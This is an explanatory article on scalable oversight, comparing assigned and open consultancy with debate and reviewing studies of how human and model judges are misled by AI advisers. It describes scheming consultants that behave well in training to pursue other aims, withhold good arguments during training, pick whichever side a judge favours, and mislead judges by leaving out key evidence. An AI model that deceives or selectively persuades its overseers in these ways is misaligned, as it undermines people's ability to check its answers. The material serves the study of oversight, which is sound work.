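A hypothetical judge, Ana, accepts 96% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Another, Ben, accepts 80% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. When half the answers are right, both judges are correct 78% of the time, the same as the human judges in the trial by Khan and colleagues. When the consultant is right 90% of the time, Ana's accuracy is 92.4% and Ben's is 79.6%. Ben can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but he would make fewer mistakes by accepting every answer, which would make him correct 90% of the time.

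In general, judging beats always agreeing only if the wrong answers the judge catches outnumber the right answers the judge throws away:

(1 − *r*) × (1 − false acceptance) > *r* × (1 − true acceptance)

For Ana this holds until the consultant is right about 94% of the time, and for Ben until about 79%. The more reliable the consultant, the fewer right answers a judge can reject before always agreeing becomes more accurate. But overall accuracy may be the wrong goal if accepting a wrong answer is dangerous and rejecting a right one only wastes some time. Ben may then be the best overseer of the three, because out of 100 answers he accepts 2.4 wrong ones, while Ana accepts 4 and the person who always agrees accepts 10.

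An average over right and wrong assignments therefore does not show how useful a judge would be in ordinary use. That requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and even these may change with the setting. A judge who knows that the consultant is wrong half the time has good reason to be suspicious, and will probably accept a larger share of both right and wrong answers from one that is nearly always right. The wrong answers would also be different. Experimenters assign them whether or not the consultant finds them plausible, while a model choosing its own answers makes mistakes mostly on harder questions, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer of those mistakes. However, a model that is simply mistaken has not been told to win at all costs, and may admit a weakness in its argument when the judge asks about it.

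The results for assigned consultancy are most informative about cases where a usually reliable consultant is wrong but argues persuasively. They give good reason to doubt that a judge would notice the error. How often such cases arise, and whether caution leads the judge to reject more right answers than wrong ones, depend on the consultant's own error rate. The experiment deliberately removes that rate by assigning right and wrong answers equally often.

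## What changes when the consultant chooses its own answer

In open consultancy, the consultant decides which answer to defend, so its error rate affects the result again. The researcher Fabien Roger proposed this version in March 2024 as a better way to use an expert model than assigning it an answer at random. Roger had in mind a model that knows more than the judge and may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training so it can pursue other aims later. Roger argued that letting even such a model choose its answer can work, as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible.

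During training, the consultant reads a question with two possible answers, picks one and justifies it. The judge reads the justification and estimates how likely that answer is to be right. This probability is the consultant's reward, much as in RLHF. When developers later have a new question, they ask the trained consultant which answer it would defend if it were still in training, and use that answer without consulting the judge.

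Most experiments since then have kept a judge who accepts or rejects the consultant's answer, and researchers score the judge's decision. A judge who wrongly rejects many right answers scores badly, but could still train a good consultant in Roger's scheme if they find wrong answers even less convincing.

### Roger's argument

For any question, let c_c be the probability the judge would assign to the right answer after reading the consultant's best case for it. Let c_i be the probability the judge would assign to the wrong answer after reading the consultant's best case for that one. Roger first assumes that the consultant knows both numbers.

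Suppose the judge would be 90% confident in the right answer if the consultant defended it (c_c = 0.9) and 70% confident in the wrong answer if the consultant defended that instead (c_i = 0.7). The consultant earns more by defending the right answer, even if it would prefer to mislead the judge. If the consultant were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, a judge who accepts anything above 50% would accept both and be right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that 70% is low for a right answer to this question. In open consultancy the judge doesn't need to know this, because the consultant's choice depends only on which of the two numbers is larger.

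If both numbers are 0.8, the reward is the same for either answer, so a consultant that wants to mislead can pick the wrong one every time without losing reward. Under assigned consultancy, the answer would still be right half the time. Roger responds that anyone who knows the judge cannot tell the answers apart should toss a coin instead of consulting a model. That is true, but an overseer often won't know which questions are like this.

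If c_c is 0.7 and c_i is 0.9, training pushes even a well-meaning consultant towards the wrong answer. Assigned consultancy would again be right half the time if the judge accepts both cases, but always wrong if the judge accepts only cases above 80%.

Leaving ties aside, a fully trained consultant with access to both numbers is therefore right on exactly the questions where c_c is larger. If the right answer is easier to argue for on 85 questions out of 100, the consultant gets 85 right. Making the right answer even easier to argue for on those 85 would not help with the other 15. Roger drew evidence from the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues that right answers are more convincing on average. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the wrong answer is more convincing.

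### A toy model with a noisy judge

Roger also argued that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate, and gave several toy models to show how. In one of them, the judge's reactions are mostly noise. Convincingness is now a score that can take any value, drawn at random from a normal distribution with a slightly higher average for the right answer:

c_c ~ N(ε, σ²) and c_i ~ N(−ε, σ²), with ε much smaller than σ

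A debate compares one draw of each score, and the higher score wins. The difference between the scores has a mean of 2ε and a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so

P(the right answer wins the debate) = Φ(√2 × ε / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If ε is a tenth of σ, the right answer wins only 56% of debates. An open consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always defending the side with the higher average score, which is the right answer. Training averages out the noise that decides a single debate.

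Roger's model assumes that the consultant can't predict how a judge will react on a particular occasion. If it could foresee both scores, it would defend the answer with the higher one and would be right 56% of the time, no more often than debate. More capable AI models may well be better at predicting their judges, which would reduce consultancy's advantage over debate. Roger also assumed that the two arguments are just as convincing side by side as they are separately, and called the assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

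Another possible advantage is that an open consultant can work out the answer before choosing which one to defend. When only a long calculation can settle a mathematical claim, for example, a consultant with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result would contradict the answer it has to defend.

Roger listed several ways the method could fail, all of which also apply to debate. A scheming model might avoid trying good arguments during training, so that the reward never reinforces them. A few wrong answers might cause a catastrophe before training could correct the model. And a model might become so persuasive that it could argue equally well for right and wrong answers.

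### Objections to the argument

Akbir Khan, first author on the 2024 experiments with more persuasive models, objected in the discussion of the proposal that how convincing an argument is depends partly on the protocol. A model can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one of them may accept it, whichever it is. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two, and each side can attack the other's reasoning. The judge's probabilities for the two answers must then add up to 1, whereas in separate consultancies both could be close to 1.

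Roger's argument can hold even if both answers score highly. If c_c is 0.95 and c_i is 0.90, the consultant still does better by defending the truth. The more serious part of the objection is that nothing in consultancy ensures that c_c will be higher than c_i. In a debate, an opponent who finds the false step in a proof that √3 is rational can make the proof less convincing. A consultant defending that proof has no reason to point out the false step, so c_i stays high unless the judge finds it. Khan added that either form of consultancy should work on the questions where c_c is higher. On the others, a scheming consultant would take every chance to mislead, and assigning the answer would be safer.

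Roger replied that the proposal may have overstated how much better open consultancy is than the assigned version. He also agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable models, because the way arguments interact is often important. But he thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter and for which tasks.

A researcher involved in the earlier experiments defended the even split on different grounds, as a tool for comparing methods of supervision rather than a way to answer real questions. The split prevents judges from scoring high through trust alone, and starting at 50% makes a difference between methods easier to detect.

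Roger also suggested comparing open consultancy with an open form of debate. A model rewarded for winning debates would learn to choose the answer it expected to win with and defend it against the next most promising one. He accepted that assigned consultancy makes sense as a diagnostic baseline for people developing debate, but he still regarded open consultancy as the method to beat for someone who wants the best available answer from an untrusted expert.

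### Separating the judge's skill from the consultant's knowledge

Comparing raw accuracy can mislead because it can change with how often the consultant defends the right answer, even if the judge's acceptance rates stay the same. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer, *t* the judge's true acceptance rate and *f* the judge's false acceptance rate. With two possible answers, the judge's accuracy is *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*), and *p* is ½ when the experimenter assigns the answers.

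The table compares a judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones with one who accepts 80% of both and one who accepts everything.

| Who picks the answer | Consultant right | Accepts 80% of right, 60% of wrong | Accepts 80% of both | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter (assigned) | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Consultant (open) | 90% | 76% | 74% | 90% |
| Consultant (open) | 30% | 52% | 38% | 30% |

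When the consultant is right 90% of the time, the first judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, although the judge is no better than before at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who can't tell them apart at all reaches 74%, so nearly all of the 76% comes from the consultant's knowledge and the judge's general willingness to agree. The first judge would do better by accepting every answer, which would give 90% accuracy.

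When the consultant is right only 30% of the time, the first judge is less accurate (52%) but more useful. Telling right answers from wrong ones now makes it 14 points more accurate than a judge that accepts 80% of answers at random, and it is 22 points more accurate than one that accepts every answer. Even so, only 24 of the 66 answers it accepts are right.

Experiments on open consultancy therefore need to report both acceptance rates as well as the consultant's own accuracy.

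### Early experiments

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues came before Roger's proposal, but Kenton and colleagues describe the experiment's method as similar to open consultancy. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end. Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers instead of expert checks.

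Five participants each answered the same 100 exam questions, and a second group of five each answered the same 100 questions about stories. With the assistant's help, people were about 10 points more accurate than the assistant alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been unaided. Agreeing with the assistant every time would only have matched its accuracy, so people must have corrected some of its mistakes. The researchers note that people could ask the same question in several ways, check the replies for consistency and combine them with their own judgement.

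The participants did more than accept or reject, though. They could also choose an option the assistant had not suggested. When there are more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the judge then finds the right one. If *g* is the chance of doing so,

accuracy with chosen answers = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *g*

Participants' own knowledge would have raised *g*. The assistant was also a 2022 model that often made mistakes on these questions, and nobody had trained it to win arguments about them.

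Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy more directly in 2024, although no consultant in their experiment chose its own answer. They had already run every question with the consultant assigned to each answer, so they selected the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one that the consultant model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave when asked directly. The model's direct answers were right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

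The consultant was about equally convincing to judges whether its choice was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. In the terms used above, *t* and *f* were close, and overall accuracy depended mainly on how often the consultant chose the right answer.

Judges accepted right answers about as often in these sessions as in the full set of assigned ones, but they accepted more of the wrong answers, which the model itself had believed. Both sets came from the same experiment and used the same instructions, so the difference must lie in the questions. The researchers suggest that questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average. The consultant and the judge, both language models, may also tend to find the same wrong answers plausible.

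Overall accuracy may barely change when this happens. If the first judge in the table accepted 80% of the wrong answers instead of 60%, the judge could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet with a consultant that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall only from 76% to 74%.

The first version of this analysis mistakenly selected sessions by the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's. Kenton and colleagues found the error after Roger pointed out that weak judges seemed to be scoring lower than they would have by just trusting the consultant. In the corrected results, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant alone, as one would expect if they nearly always agreed with it.

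### What an opponent adds when the choice is open

Kenton and colleagues compared these results with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model believes and an opponent has to defend the other. Judges rejected far more wrong choices than in open consultancy, but also somewhat more right ones. Whether this improves overall accuracy depends on how often the first debater is right. It does so only if

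(fall in false acceptance) / (fall in true acceptance) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

When the model is right on 88% of questions, false acceptance has to fall by more than 7.3 points for every point lost in true acceptance for the judge's overall accuracy to improve. At 84% the ratio is about 5.3, and at 71% it is about 2.4. This helps explain why open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on questions with a hidden text, where the consultant was right most often. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges still did better with consultancy. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers could still reasonably prefer open debate.

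Part of the drawback comes from forcing the opponent to disagree even when the first debater is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes this requirement. The consultant writes its own solution to a problem and defends it. In the debate version, a critic also examines the solution and decides whether to agree with it. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles with coloured grids, and the judge could see the whole problem. Judges asked no questions because a preliminary test had found that questions brought no significant benefit.

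The study measured success with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. Each score is high when the judge finds most of the solutions in that group and includes few from the other. Because the two scores count equally, macro-F1 penalises automatic agreement. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of only 0.47. The judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a lower accuracy, 76%, but a higher macro-F1, 0.55.

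The most detailed results are for programming problems with Qwen3.5-122B as the consultant. The researchers tried two sizes of judge and two sets of instructions, one simple and one longer. Only the longer set included directions to treat the consultant's defence as biased and to work through an example, and guidance on when to call a solution wrong.

| Judge and instructions | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's view | Debate |
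|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, longer | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, longer | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Letting the consultant defend its solution raised the score by 0.03 at most. The choice of judge and instructions made a larger difference. Removing the longer instructions, which told the judge to be suspicious, raised the smaller judge's score in consultancy by 0.08, apparently because they had led it to overrule correct solutions. When the judges had the critic's view, scores were about the same for both judges and both sets of instructions.

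Elasky and colleagues conclude that a one-sided defence makes judges more likely to agree whether or not the solution is correct. On the grid puzzles, for instance, explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions but also led them to accept more wrong ones. Debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy in three of the five pairings of consultant and judge, by 14 to 16 points with the main instructions. In those pairings, false acceptance fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and true acceptance stayed roughly the same. Because the critic was free to agree, debate here avoided much of the disadvantage that Kenton and colleagues found in open debate.

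In the other two pairings, debate had no detectable effect. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. For example, reviewers found that gpt-oss-20B, as the judge, had checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct decisions in consultancy but in only 16–31% of its correct decisions when it also saw a critic. With only five pairings, it is hard to say which problem matters more, or whether both reflect weaker models.

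Adding a critic to check the solution helped the judge, but adding a second consultant to propose and defend its own solution did not. The researchers tried a second consultant in two pairings. It made no significant difference in one (0.695 to 0.717, p = 0.24) and made the judge worse in the other (0.694 to 0.638, p = 0.003).

### Which side a consultant picks when it wants to persuade

Roger was not surprised that judges in the 2024 experiment failed to catch the consultant's honest mistakes. In response to Kenton and colleagues, he described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, but not to correct the model when it is wrong. He wanted to know whether a model trained to be convincing would defend the answer it believes or the one that is easier to argue for. Selecting sessions by the model's direct answers cannot settle that question, because this method assumes that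 the consultant defends what it believes.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer by asking models to choose a side to win over a judge. They used 145 questions without established right answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, first gave their views several times, and the researchers kept only questions on which all four were consistent. Before each consultancy, the consultant read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with its view, then chose which side to defend.

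When the models were given a description of the judge, they often switched to the side that judge would favour. Without a description, they rarely departed from their own view. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy than in debate, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. A consultant that chooses its own side may therefore choose it to suit the judge. If the judge starts with a false belief, the wrong answer may be easier to argue for, and a consultant rewarded for persuasion would have a reason to defend it.

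However, the models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they had originally believed, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it. This may support Roger's hope that honest arguments are more convincing, but it could also reflect the judge's prior beliefs. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the person in the description. It chose the same side of a question in 77.7% of consultancies on average, whichever model was arguing and whichever side that model defended. The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge shared many of the consultants' views, they would win more often when arguing for those views, whether or not they were sincere.

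The study also prompted the models to be persuasive without training them, so it shows what they do when asked to persuade, not what they would learn from being rewarded for it. Roger suggested testing what they would learn by training a consultant, on questions with known answers, to choose a side and convince the judge, with a small added reward for wrong answers. If the consultant still learned to defend right answers, the judge's reactions would be giving it a real incentive to tell the truth. If it started to defend wrong ones, its honesty before training would not have been evidence of such an incentive.

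## How a single adviser misleads a human judge

A consultant can mislead a judge without saying anything false. Suppose the conference organiser asks a model whether to book a certain hall for 300 people. The hall has 320 seats, but last month the fire service limited it to 250 people until the venue repairs an exit. The model recommends booking it. The organiser might take this bad advice for any of three reasons, even if every fact the model gives is true.

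The model may leave out evidence. It says that the hall has 320 seats and that 310 people attended a conference there last year, but doesn't mention the inspection. The organiser weighs these facts sensibly but doesn't have the decisive one.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what a person already believes. Suppose the organiser spoke at the hall last year and loved it. This time the model mentions the new limit, along with the seats and last year's conference. The organiser focuses on the seats and assumes the venue will finish the repairs in time.

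Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to information against it. Here the organiser has no opinion about the hall, but the model was right about the last twenty venues. The model gives the number of seats and attaches the inspection report, and the organiser books the hall without opening the report.

A question about recent inspections would help in the first case. In the other two, the organiser already has the information and needs to take it seriously. The problems also make each other worse, since a judge who likes or trusts an answer is less likely to ask what the consultant left out.

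### Evidence the judge never sees

Michael and colleagues found that judges' mistakes with human consultants most often happened because the judge failed to get key evidence, which was a cause in 52% of mistakes. A mistake could have several causes. In 24% the consultant played to a false intuition the judge held, and in 20% the judge missed a clear argument for the right answer. Rhetoric and style played a part in only 8%. The sample is small. Judges were wrong in about 25 of 96 consultancies, so 52% is about 13 sessions.

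The consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, so they did not hide the decisive passage by refusing to quote. The researchers suggest that consultants quoted so much because judges had little reason to believe their unsupported claims. In a debate, by contrast, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it.

A consultant needs skill to mislead a judge by leaving out evidence. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one (87% against 74%), perhaps because a clumsy lie gave it away. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with more capable consultants and larger bodies of evidence. Khan and colleagues' results with GPT-4-Turbo fit this expectation. Missing evidence was an even more common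 cause of the judges' mistakes in that study, and judges had misread the session or overlooked key evidence in only 11% of them.

### When one interested adviser is enough

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a decision-maker depends on information from people who want a particular decision. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that a single interested party can be enough to bring out all the relevant facts if its statements are verifiable and the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the party wants. The usual view had been that competition between interested parties brings out these facts.

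The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) illustrates the argument with a seller who knows how much fat a food contains. The seller has to tell the truth but can be vague. A sceptical buyer interprets every claim in the way least favourable to the seller, so "not more than 30% fat" means exactly 30%. A seller whose food contains 10% or 20% fat will state the exact figure so that the buyer doesn't assume a higher one. Only a seller whose food contains 30% has no reason to be precise, because the buyer already assumes that figure.

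In general, let *x* be the true quality of the product, with higher values better for the seller. A truthful claim is a set *S* of possible values that includes *x*. The sceptical buyer acts as if the quality were the lowest value in the set, and

min *S* ≤ *x*, with equality when the seller states *x* exactly

so no vague claim can earn the seller more than the exact truth. Economists call this process unravelling. The organiser could use it by asking, "What is the legal limit on numbers today, and which document states it?" and treating any vague reply as bad news. No second adviser would be needed.

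This works only if the organiser knows that such limits exist. A judge can treat silence about a fact as suspicious only if they know the fact exists. The buyer in the textbook knows that food has a fat content, but the judge of a story may not know that a character made a promise in chapter three. The judge therefore does not meet the requirement that the decision-maker knows which facts are relevant. Verification is also incomplete, because a verified quotation does not rule out a contrary passage elsewhere.

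Even a judge who asks the right question may not know whether the consultant has an answer. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when it is uncertain how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of it. Take a fact that is equally likely to help or hurt the consultant's case, and let *q* be the chance that the consultant has evidence about it. The consultant shows the evidence only if it helps. After a silence,

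P(the fact hurts the consultant's case) = 1 / (2 − *q*)

If the consultant certainly has the evidence (*q* = 100%), silence proves that the fact is unfavourable. If *q* is 50%, the probability that the fact is unfavourable after silence is 67%. If *q* is 10%, it is only 53%, hardly more than before the judge asked.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that a small number of possible responses can also prevent full unravelling. The seller in the textbook wants the buyer to think as well of the product as possible, so each improvement is worth revealing. But if the judge can only accept or reject, a consultant gains nothing from giving more detail once the judge is going to accept. Consultants with good cases and consultants with rather weak ones can therefore make the same vague statement, and the judge may accept them all.

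People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after each session, but someone who asks a chatbot a question they can't check gets no such feedback.

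Milgrom and Roberts also find that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and sophistication. A rival venue, for example, would have good reason to mention the fire inspection. This is close to the argument for debate, but Milgrom and Roberts add that competition is not enough in general if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed.

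### Deferring to a consultant that is usually right

Assigned consultancy is a poor test of automation bias, because judges have no reason to trust a consultant that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues instead told participants that the model was usually but not always correct, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time.

In their reanalysis of the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues also looked at how long people had talked to the assistant. On the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and accuracy was highest when they didn't talk to the assistant at all. If careful questioning explained the participants' gains, one might expect the opposite. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer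 and otherwise deferred to the assistant. But harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning did harm. On the story questions, conversation length made no significant difference.

#### Study 1: conversation with the model

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 in any way they liked. The instructions recommended methods that had seemed to work in 2022, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each option separately. Half also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

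The conversations raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. The average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when the answer was wrong, so participants had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, but not enough to improve on the model's accuracy. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and only 72 of the 192 got that question right.

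The researchers read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The rest involved luck, slips or outside knowledge. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

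Reading arguments for both answers made participants less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, though the result for wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Participants who read both arguments also gave less well calibrated probabilities.

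#### Study 2: research on the web

The second study gave people more time and an independent source of information. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects. For each question, participants gave a first probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

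The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group beat the consultant's 75%. In a first wave of 67 people, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and were told more clearly that they could research for longer. Specialists reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

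More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant, who ended up more confident in a wrong answer, found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not settle a legal question and accepted the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The first explanation resembles confirmation bias, and the second is deference to a reliable machine.

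Becoming more confident after an unsuccessful search is not irrational in itself. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer, and research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the judge should be

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%

sure. But when the answer is wrong, the search will sometimes expose it, and confidence should then drop to zero. Averaged over all wrong answers, the judge's confidence should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the study it rose, which suggests that participants treated agreement with the model as stronger evidence than it was. With only 12 wrong answers, though, misleading web pages on a few questions could have had the same effect.

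A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any answer from GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but this spread is what we would expect if most people who saw the consultant's answer adopted it. Deferring to the model would protect weak researchers from their own mistakes but also keep strong ones from doing better than the model.

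### Judges who already hold a view

In Study 2, participants confirmed a belief that the consultant had given them, whereas Rahman and colleagues studied people who arrived with their own beliefs. They selected 68 people from 650 candidates, half who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of it. The participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, so someone with mainstream views could easily be wrong about a detail. The consultant cited real sources whichever side it defended.

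The table shows how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant, depending on whether it supported or opposed their first answer.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, supports the judge's first answer | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right, opposes it | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong, supports it | 90 | 81.1% | 90.7% | 72.3% |
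| Wrong, opposes it | 140 | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |

Judges accepted a wrong consultant's answer in 81% of sessions where it matched their own first answer and in 51% of those where it did not. Some of that gap may reflect knowledge rather than bias, because a judge who started with the right answer may have had good reasons for it.

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges switched answers in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant opposed their first answer. Judges abandoned half of the correct first answers that the consultant argued against. Strong initial confidence offered limited protection. Among judges who were right and at least 70% confident at the start, 27% finished with the wrong answer, compared with 13% in debates.

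Overall, judges accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. Mainstream judges accepted 71% of the wrong answers, and sceptical judges accepted 53%. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, while sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 59% to 64%. People who trust scientific authority may be easier to mislead with scientific citations, but the difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant once the researchers controlled for politics and experience with language models.

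The consultants rarely appealed to emotion. When two language models classified the arguments, the most common technique was presenting evidence that conflicted with the opposing view, whether the consultant was right or wrong. This is selective evidence again, and it could influence even judges with firm opinions.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

If judges defer to an AI's verdict, one remedy is to withhold it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by varying what a fact-checking assistant showed people.

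Raters had to decide whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth group worked without it. The main comparison used 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

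Raters who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, up from 71% without help. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 79% of the time when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters, scoring 64.0% against 61.5%. This was the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy.

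The finding fits the earlier result that judges did best when the consultant could quote but not argue. But it offers a remedy only for automation bias, not for missing evidence. Jain and colleagues' assistant was meant to find the truth, and its raters could search the web. A misleading consultant could still choose which quotations to show. Hiding the verdict may also achieve little if the judge can guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy" and give the example of an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is truthful in claiming to be aligned and already expects the answer to be yes.

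### Committing to an answer first

Another remedy is to make judges decide before they see the advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance because it forced people to think about the question themselves. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment gave a first answer and still accepted many wrong answers, so this remedy is not enough. These experiments don't measure how much it helped, because none had a comparison group that skipped the first answer.

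A first answer is also only as reliable as the judge's knowledge. In Study 1, people's first answers were right 55% of the time, so sticking to them would have been a mistake. Committing to an answer might even strengthen confirmation bias by giving the judge a position to defend. Reading an argument for each answer, as half the participants in Study 1 did, avoids that risk and measurably helps somewhat when the model is wrong.

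### Giving people the cases where they add something

Recchia and colleagues discuss a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Together they tended to beat both only when the people were better at the task than the AI. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for the cases where people still did better than the AI.

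Their AI rater was right about 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of several unaided people was right about 80.6%. To measure the AI's confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and recorded how often it gave its most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The benefit of handing those sentences to people is

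gain = share of cases handed over × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

which comes to 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people also saw the assistant's search results and quotations, it reached 91.3%.

Practice may explain some of that last improvement, because the assisted ratings came later and from a pool that included people who had already done the task. In a final round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start, and the combination of unaided people and the AI was right 90.3% of the time. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate, so help that suits beginners can hinder experienced judges.

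Dividing the work in this way also addresses another problem, which is that a judge gains less from checking a consultant as it becomes more reliable. If each answer takes 20 minutes to research, a judge comes across a wrong one about every 80 minutes when the consultant is right 75% of the time, but only about every 17 hours when it is right 98% of the time. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance often reflects a reasonable trade-off between effort and benefit, so telling judges to concentrate is unlikely to solve it. Checking is more worthwhile when people see only the doubtful cases. The AI was wrong about one in eight sentences overall, but about two in five of those it handed over.

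The drawback is that nobody checks the rest. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were in sentences where its answers had mostly agreed with each other. A consultant that held a settled false belief or misled consistently would produce errors of this kind, and its confidence would keep them from reaching the human judge.

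## What happens when an answer is sent back for revision

A judge who doubts an answer can hand the case to someone else, as Jain and colleagues did with their doubtful sentences. More often, people send the answer back to the model that wrote it. The conference organiser might ask for more support ("Which records show that every speaker is free?"), name an error ("Lee has two sessions at 10:15") or just ask, "Are you sure?"

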